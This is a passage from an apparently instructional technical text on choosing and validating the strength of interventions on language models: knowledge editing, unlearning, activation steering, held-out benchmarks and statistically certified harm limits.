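Removing the correct preceding tokens explains only a small part of the fall for ROME and MEMIT. Most of it appears when the answer is no longer cut off at the correct length. The models repeated the answer, drifted to another subject or contradicted themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding task instructions to the question raised the bottom row to 55.6% for ROME and 52.8% for FT-M, so some of the failures depend on the prompt. Llama-3-8b is also not a chat model and may tend to run on even without an edit. Running the unedited model on the same prompts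 would separate that habit from the effect of the edit.

The choice of score changed which method looked best. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 99.8% and MEMIT 92.9% under the usual evaluation, but WISE scored 21.6% and MEMIT 55.2% under the realistic one. Yang and colleagues did not vary λ, so their results don't show which λ would score best in free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core metric, and notes that methods with good teacher-forced scores often do much worse in free generation after aggressive weight updates. Teacher-forced scores would then tend to favour edits that are too strong.

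A strength that works for one edit may also fail when edits accumulate. Single edits did little harm to unrelated facts. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success under realistic scoring was between 6.5% and 12.4% on the three models tested, and ROME and MEMIT were close to zero. FT-M still succeeded 53.1% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat, but accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 7.2%. On Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did better when it inserted all the facts in one batch, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% for 1,000 facts at any batch size. If a product will receive new facts every week, the developer should choose λ by testing it on a long series of edits.

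### Weighing forgetting against retention

Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private data or instructions for weapons. The crudest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the unwanted text. Most others add a second term that protects everything else, and the weight on that term sets the strength. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations and minimizes

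‖h_forget − cu‖² + λ‖h_retain − h_original‖²

The first term pushes activations on unwanted text toward a random direction u, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. A larger λ makes unlearning gentler. The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector and, like a steering coefficient, is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of an activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets c from that length.

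Researchers usually choose λ using two multiple-choice tests: WMDP for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and MMLU for general knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fixes the weight on forgetting at 1 and selects the retain weights this way. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tried retain weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, along with other RMU settings. Most combinations either left the model unaffected or badly harmed it, and the selected weight was 1,000. The useful range was so narrow that a finer search around 1,000 might well have found a better value.

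After unlearning, a model can score low on a test even though somebody could still extract the knowledge from it. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable several scores remain when someone tries to recover the knowledge. They used manipulative prompts, decoded the model's intermediate layers and briefly retrained the model on the forgotten data. A common score based on word overlap with the correct answer was among the least reliable.

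Extraction strength was the most reliable measure. It is one minus the share of an answer that the model needs as a prompt before it can complete the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. The score should be low for unwanted knowledge and high for everything else.

### Comparing methods at the same retained ability

If one unlearned model has forgotten more and another has retained more, you can't tell from the results which method is better, because either might win at a different strength. Wang and colleagues had this problem with a Llama-2-7B model that had learned facts about invented authors and then had to forget 10% of them. The KL method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the unwanted answers as rejected ones.

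Their solution is to weaken each unlearned model until it retains enough:

θ_new = θ + m(θ_unlearned − θ)

This method scales a task vector by m, the largest value between 0 and 1 at which the model keeps at least 90% of its original extraction strength on other data. The models being compared then differ only in how much unwanted knowledge remains.

| Model | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Unwanted knowledge (lower is better) |
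|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| KL, as trained | 0.269 | 0.031 |
| NPO, as trained | 0.694 | 0.162 |
| KL, rescaled | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO, rescaled | 0.777 | 0.370 |

As trained, KL forgets more and NPO retains more. At the same retained knowledge, KL leaves less of the unwanted knowledge behind.

A developer could match the methods by changing λ instead, but each new λ requires another training run, and the results vary erratically. After rescaling, KL runs with retain weights of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 left 0.43, 0.62, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.28 of the unwanted knowledge. Adjusting m requires no training and changes both scores fairly smoothly.

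Rescaling an edit can change which unlearning method looks better. In Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments, gradient ascent reduced the largest model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 16.3%, but when they mixed the resulting weights with the original ones, the trade-off was better than with subtracted task vectors. *GRU* (2025) applies Wang and colleagues' procedure at retention targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, and reports that its method improves both gradient ascent and NPO at each target.

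### What matching leaves open

The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the retention target. Wang and colleagues state that the ranking stayed the same at targets of 40%, 60% and 90% when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, but it changed in their figures for Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent ranked third of six methods at the two lower targets and last at 90%, while NPO rose from fourth to second. A developer should therefore set the target according to the ability the product needs, or compare methods at several targets as *GRU* does.

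Rescaling can also only weaken the unlearning, because m can't exceed 1. At the 40% target, the NPO model still retained 65% of its original score, so the comparison was not really matched. Methods that unlearn too little need retraining at a higher strength before anyone can compare them fairly at a low target.

KL's lead in the table nearly disappears when the questions are rephrased. Both methods then scored 0.124 for remaining unwanted knowledge, and NPO scored slightly higher for retained knowledge, 0.510 against 0.473. The retention score covers only other facts about invented authors. Two models with equal scores on those facts could differ widely in mathematics or coding, so a developer should also test the abilities that users rely on.

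Matching doesn't remove differences in tuning either. In the 10% experiment, RMU left 0.753 of the unwanted knowledge. Another value of c at the same layer left 0.582, though it also kept somewhat less of the knowledge meant to be retained. Part of RMU's poor result may therefore come from the chosen setting.

The better of two methods may still not be good enough. After rescaling, the KL model has an extraction strength of 0.279 on facts it was supposed to forget. If those facts were people's medical records, neither rescaled model would be fit for release. The developer would have to accept a greater loss of other abilities or find another method.

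## Testing the chosen strength before relying on it

The strength with the best validation score still has to pass checks that weren't used to choose it. Before running them, the engineer fixes the strength and everything else that affects the answers, such as the prompt and the sampling settings, and writes down which results would be good enough.

*TRACE* (2026) is a recent example of a method whose steering strength is easy to fix before testing. It steers language models away from harmful answers and tries strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on 200 harmful and 200 safe validation responses for each combination of model and dataset. A higher strength replaces the default of 0.5 only if harmful answers become rarer and the text stays within four quality limits. One limit allows steering to spoil at most 20 of the 200 safe responses. Harmful answers became rarer with every increase in strength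 in all six combinations, so a rule without quality limits would always have chosen 1. With the limits, two combinations moved to 0.75 and the rest stayed at 0.5. *TRACE* then used those strengths unchanged on the official test sets.

### From a frozen choice to a decision

In the flattery example, the one-standard-error rule chose strength 3, at which 17 of 50 validation answers were flattering. Suppose the engineer has 200 unused test questions and has decided to accept a flattery rate of at most 45%. The engineer runs the full set of questions three times and gets 78 flattering answers at strength 3, 132 without steering, and 92 with a plain instruction not to flatter.

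Strength 3 meets the limit, at 39%. It did better on validation, at 34%, but the difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. A gap of more than 15 points would suggest that the two sets contain different kinds of question, or that something changed between the runs.

The comparison with the plain instruction is closer. Suppose only the instructed model flattered on 30 questions, and only the steered model did on 16. The difference of 14 has a standard error of √46, or about 6.8, so steering is ahead by just over two standard errors. If steering also makes answers less coherent, the instruction may be the better choice. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

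The next test uses a measure of the same goal that had no role in choosing the strength. For example, people could compare 60 pairs of answers, one steered and one unsteered, without knowing which is which. If they preferred the steered answer in only 24 pairs, chance could explain the result, but the strength would still fail because the engineer needs evidence that steering helps.

The engineer then tries different kinds of input, such as long conversations, other languages, or messages from customers with bad news. The engineer keeps the strength fixed, as in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, and runs the unsteered model on the same inputs for comparison.

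| Check | Result that sends the strength back | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, run once | It misses a limit set in advance | The strength, or the intervention if no strength passes |
| Unused measure of the same goal | It shows no improvement | The score |
| Different inputs | The effect disappears, or harm exceeds its limit | The validation set, which should include such inputs |
| No intervention, and a plain prompt | Either does about as well | Nothing; use the simpler option |

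Lowering the strength is often the wrong response to a failed check. If the judge's scores improve greatly but people see no improvement, a weaker setting chosen using the same judge will probably have the same fault.

Whatever the decision, the engineer should report the score at every strength tested, the selection rule, and the number of configurations tried, including those with abandoned layers or vectors. Readers with other priorities can use these scores to choose a different strength, and they can use the number of configurations to estimate how much of the validation score is due to luck.

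### Why a rejected strength uses up the test data

An engineer who lowers the strength a little after a failure and runs the same test again is using the test questions to choose, which makes them validation questions. Suppose an unacceptable strength has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineer tries five unacceptable strengths, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Reusing the same questions usually lowers this chance, because neighbouring strengths tend to pass or fail together, but it stays above 5%. The engineer has also read the failed answers before the retest, and may fix those in particular.

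The old test questions are still useful for the next search. To allow for more than one attempt, an engineer with 600 questions could split them into three batches of 200 and use one per attempt, keeping the others unseen until needed. Each batch gives a less precise result than all 600 would. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points instead of 2.

A rerun is harmless if the failure had nothing to do with the strength, for example if the grading script crashed halfway. The engineer should mention the rerun in the report, because people look harder for bugs after a bad result than after a good one.

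### Benchmarks kept out of development

Fresh questions from the same benchmark can't show whether developers have tuned a model to that benchmark's quirks, so some developers withhold whole benchmarks during development. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early and unusually detailed case. The developers used 12 evaluations to guide their work, covering skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. They kept seven others, designed through a separate process, for testing the finished models.

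IFEval, one of the development benchmarks, tests 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The developers wrote a withheld counterpart, IFEval-OOD, with 52 new kinds. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD.

That gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the new instructions may be harder. The score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from another developer, fell similarly, from 80.6% to 26.1%. A more informative test is whether a decision that improved the development score also improved the withheld one. The table shows the change in points.

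| Decision | Development benchmark | Withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic "persona" data (8B) | IFEval: +19.2 | IFEval-OOD: −0.4 |
| Add WildChat conversations (8B) | IFEval: +2.7 | IFEval-OOD: −3.2 |
| Preference training (8B) | MATH: +10.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: +0.7 |
| Preference training (70B) | MATH: +8.6 | DeepMind Mathematics: −0.3 |
| All training after fine-tuning (70B) | HumanEval: −0.5 | BigCodeBench: +9.4 |

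The first row's result comes from the persona data, which included about 30,000 examples built around IFEval's own 25 kinds of instruction. The model learned those and little that carried over to others. In mathematics, the developers mainly blame formatting. Their models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires. On DeepMind Mathematics, this interfered with both the reasoning and the program that extracts the answers.

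The last row shows the opposite error. The later training stages nearly doubled the larger model's score on the harder withheld problems, but someone looking only at HumanEval would conclude that they did nothing for coding.

The gains carried over, on average, to the withheld benchmarks. Between fine-tuning and the final 8B model, the average over the paired benchmarks rose from 64.9 to 68.8 on the development benchmarks and from 29.9 to 32.4 on the withheld ones. However, the developers found the clearest overfitting on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks they had also used to pick the final 8B checkpoint. An average can therefore rise even when individual decisions overfit.

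The withheld suite included no safety test. The 8B model's average on the development safety tests fell from 93.1 after fine-tuning to 85.5 at the end, and the withheld suite could not show whether the loss was larger on other safety tests. For an intervention meant to make a model safer, a safety test would be the most important one to withhold.

Later open models also withheld some benchmarks during development. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on development benchmarks largely carried over to withheld ones, and urges all developers to declare which benchmarks they monitored. *Olmo 3* (2025) withholds four: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard and a coding test called LBPP. It also shows how strongly the choice of development benchmarks can shape a model. When its developers chose training data using tests that emphasised mathematics or coding, the resulting mixtures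 favoured those skills.

A withheld benchmark doesn't stay independent forever. The Tülu 3 report published results on MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics and used BIG-Bench Hard for development, so anyone who built on its recipe inherited some decisions shaped by those tests. On a smaller scale, an engineer choosing a steering strength can withhold one test for each important ability and replace it once its results have influenced a decision.

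### Certifying a limit on harm

The checks so far give estimates, but sometimes the engineer wants a stronger statement, such as "at this strength, at most 10% of answers are harmful", with a known limit on the chance that it is wrong. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this that treats each candidate setting as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

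The engineer fixes a harm limit α, here 10%, and an error level δ, here 5%. (This α is the usual symbol for the limit and has nothing to do with the steering coefficient.) For each strength, the engineer measures the harm rate R on n answers and computes a p-value, which caps the chance of seeing a rate this low if the true rate were above the limit. A simple p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

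p = exp(−2n(α − R)²) if R is below α, and p = 1 otherwise

The engineer then tests the strengths in an order fixed beforehand, usually from weakest to strongest, and stops at the first p-value above δ. This procedure is called fixed sequence testing. With n = 500, it might go like this:

| Strength | Harmful answers | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (1%) | 0.0003 | Certified |
| 2 | 20 (4%) | 0.027 | Certified |
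| 3 | 30 (6%) | 0.20 | Fails, so testing stops |
| 4 | 60 (12%) | 1 | Not tested |

Strength 2 is the highest strength the test certified as safe. Strength 3 may well be safe too, since its measured rate is 6%, but 500 answers were too few for the test to establish that.

The engineer can test several strengths, each at the full 5% level, because testing stops at the first failure. A strength is unsafe if its true harm rate is above 10%. The procedure can certify an unsafe strength only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

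The order of testing matters because an engineer who starts with the strongest setting and works down until one passes gives every unsafe strength a chance to pass by luck. This is the same mistake as retesting after a rejection. With four unsafe strengths and independent errors, the chance of certifying one of them could reach 19%.

The Bonferroni correction does not require the strengths to be tested in a particular order. It divides δ by the number of strengths. With four strengths, each p-value must be at most 0.0125, so only strength 1 would pass.

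The engineer may choose any of the strengths the procedure has certified, and may use the same data again to choose. For example, if the wanted effect peaks at strength 1, there is no reason to use 2.

### Choosing the p-value

Hoeffding's inequality often gives a larger p-value than necessary when the harm rate is low. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter formula, which gives strength 3 a p-value of about 0.003. Testing would continue to strength 4, which would fail because its measured harm rate is above the limit, so the strongest certified strength would be 3.

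When each answer is either harmful or not, the p-value can be calculated exactly, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. It is the probability of getting no more harmful answers than were observed if each answer had a 10% chance of being harmful. For 30 harmful answers in 500, this is about 0.001. A setting could pass the exact test with up to 38 harmful answers, but Hoeffding's with only up to 22. The engineer has to choose the formula, like the rest of the rule, before seeing the results.

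The difference becomes enormous for rare harms. This table shows how many answers the engineer needs to certify a limit at the 5% level when none of them is harmful:

| Harm limit | Exact test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

Sample size also limits what an ordinary quality rule can guarantee. *TRACE* allows 20 spoiled responses in 200, a measured rate of 10%, but the exact test would certify a true rate of at most 10% only if 12 or fewer were spoiled.

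### What the guarantee needs

Farzaneh and Simeone explain that this kind of guarantee limits how often the procedure selects a setting whose average harm is too high. They note that it doesn't ensure that the chosen setting is the best one, that failures never occur, or that every group of users gets the same protection.

The answers must also come from independent samples of the inputs the model will receive in use. Fifty questions with ten rewordings each are closer to 50 samples than to 500. If the questions come from patient, well-spoken volunteers, the certificate does not apply to angry customers.

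The engineer's measure must also capture the true harm. If a judge notices only half of the harmful answers, a certified limit of 10% on judged harm allows a true rate of 20%. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that correct the judge's bias by combining many of its labels with a smaller number of reliable ones.

Harm may not rise steadily with strength. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies Learn then Test to models that can stop computing at an intermediate layer, and finds that the risk often rises and falls as the setting changes. The guarantee still holds, but testing may stop at a bad weak setting and never reach a good stronger one. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them.

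The same paper rescales losses that don't run from 0 to 1, which is useful for comparing a steered model with the original. An engineer could count +1 when steering breaks a correct answer, −1 when it repairs a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, a net loss of at most 2% becomes a limit of (0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.51. With Hoeffding's formula, the same margin on the net loss takes four times as many answers as it would for a loss between 0 and 1, because the range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide.

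### Certified thresholds on language models

*ThinkJev* (2026) uses Learn then Test to decide when a model's fast mode is confident enough to answer by itself. With an error limit of 5%, the fast mode of Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of the test decisions and got 3.9% of those wrong.

The method often failed to certify any threshold. Across four error limits, it certified a threshold at three for Qwen3.5-27B, two for Qwen3.5-4B and one for Qwen3.5-9B. Testing began with the strictest confidence threshold, so a few confident mistakes were enough to stop it immediately. The 1% limit needed about 300 error-free groups of decisions, in line with the table above.

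A fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed at all four limits, but at the 10% limit its error rate on test data was 10.5%, with an interval from 9.5% to 11.7%. *ThinkJev* reports this as a violation. The result is still consistent with the method's guarantee, because the true rate may be below 10% and the guarantee allows occasional failures. Ten combinations of model and limit produced a usable threshold. If each had an independent 5% chance of exceeding its limit, at least one would do so about 40% of the time.

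These studies set confidence thresholds and exit points, but the calculation is the same for a steering strength. If no strength passes, the engineer should likewise leave the model unsteered or collect more data, rather than raise the harm limit until one does.

### Comparing methods after an equal search

An engineer may have to show that the method, as well as its strength, was the right choice. Comparing it with other methods is fair only if the engineer tuned them all about equally thoroughly.

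Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) show in *Kernelized Activation Steering* how much the search can matter. The usual steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction, while their method chooses a direction for each activation based on the examples near it. They compared the two methods on six behaviours with Gemma 2 9B, under a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour, and measured the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. Without steering, that probability was about 22%.

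| Search | Usual vector | New method (Gaussian version) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 44.0% | 49.1% | 5.1 points |
| All layers | 80.5% | 82.5% | 2.0 points |

Searching all layers improved the usual vector by 36.5 points, far more than switching to the new method did in either row. Comparing the new method after a full search with the usual vector after a two-layer search would give the new method a 38-point lead. The two searches also differ in other details, and Abdullaev and colleagues advise reading their results separately, so the shrinking lead is only suggestive.

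A narrow search can make a method look useless. For survival instinct, the search over two layers chose 0.01, the smallest strength on the list, for the usual vector, and the steered model scored 44%, the same as the unsteered model. When the search covered all layers, the same kind of vector reached 73%.

The searches weren't fully equal, even though both methods had equal access to layers. The new method comes in five versions with extra settings, and one set of results uses whichever version did best on 50 validation questions. On Mistral 7B, this choice raised its score from 70.5% for the Gaussian version to 81.3%, compared with 66.3% for the usual vector. All these scores come from separate test questions, so the lead isn't just luck on the validation questions. But the usual vector had no comparable set of versions, so its search had fewer chances to find something good. For a user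 who can run the whole search, the 15-point lead is the relevant comparison. To attribute the lead to the new idea itself, researchers should also try several ways of building the baseline's vector.

Having a wider choice sometimes led to a worse result too. For survival instinct on Gemma, the version chosen by validation score got 75.5% on the test, while the other four all got about 82%.

In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, *Steering LLMs?* tuned the strength separately for each feature and computed its scores by repeated cross-validation. The paper says that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept. The difference in tuning effort is therefore smaller than the paper suggests.

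Tuning probably isn't the main reason for its better results either. The paper also tested 100 randomly selected features with their published labels, and they scored about as poorly as features did in AxBench. The large improvement came with features that the researchers selected and labelled by a new procedure, using tags from Stack Exchange forums. Some of those features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA fine-tuning. But that score was measured on the original benchmark's concepts, and the new ones were apparently easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The fairest comparison is with prompting on the same concepts and instructions, and prompting still did better.

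The researchers took good precautions. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, then ran it on another layer and four forums they had kept out of the tuning.

An engineer can test each method on the same validation questions with the same number of configurations. The strengths should cover the same range of effects, from a barely noticeable change to a broken model, even if their numerical values differ. For a method with three settings, the engineer then has to divide the trials among them, as users would. If one method has had more trials, the engineer should report the number of trials beside its score.

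### When to retune

A strength that passed every check can become wrong without anybody touching it.

A new version of the model is the clearest reason to retest, because its activations may have a different scale or represent the behaviour in a different direction. The old vector and strength may both fail, so the engineer should rebuild the vector and repeat the sweep. A new system prompt can matter just as much. In the two-layer experiments on Gemma, Abdullaev and colleagues tuned their method to make the model more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction. The best step length was 275 with a prompt that discouraged corrigibility, 250 with no prompt, and 0.01, which is practically no steering, with a prompt that encouraged it.

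A model's rate of harmful answers can rise above a certified limit when its users change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the limit is 10%, and 2% of answers to existing customers are harmful, compared with 15% of answers to customers in a new country. The overall rate is 5.9% when the new customers make up 30% of the traffic, but 11.1% when they make up 70%. The engineer should test the new group separately before its share grows.

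A new judge can change which strength the rule selects, even if the model hasn't changed. In the invented frankness results, strength 3 had a coherence of 76 and passed a floor of 75. If a new judge gave every answer 5 points less, strength 3 would score 71, and the same rule would choose strength 2. The engineer can detect this by having both judges grade the saved answers from the last sweep. If the new judge is stricter by a constant amount, the engineer should lower the floor by that amount and can keep the same strength. If the judges disagree about which strengths are best, somebody has to read the answers and decide which judge's grades better match the goal.

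Between such changes, a small sample of recent answers each month can serve as an alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, run monthly, would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore recommend sequential tests for data that arrive over time, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often the engineer checks. If an alarm leads to a new sweep, the newly chosen strength needs its own untouched test questions.
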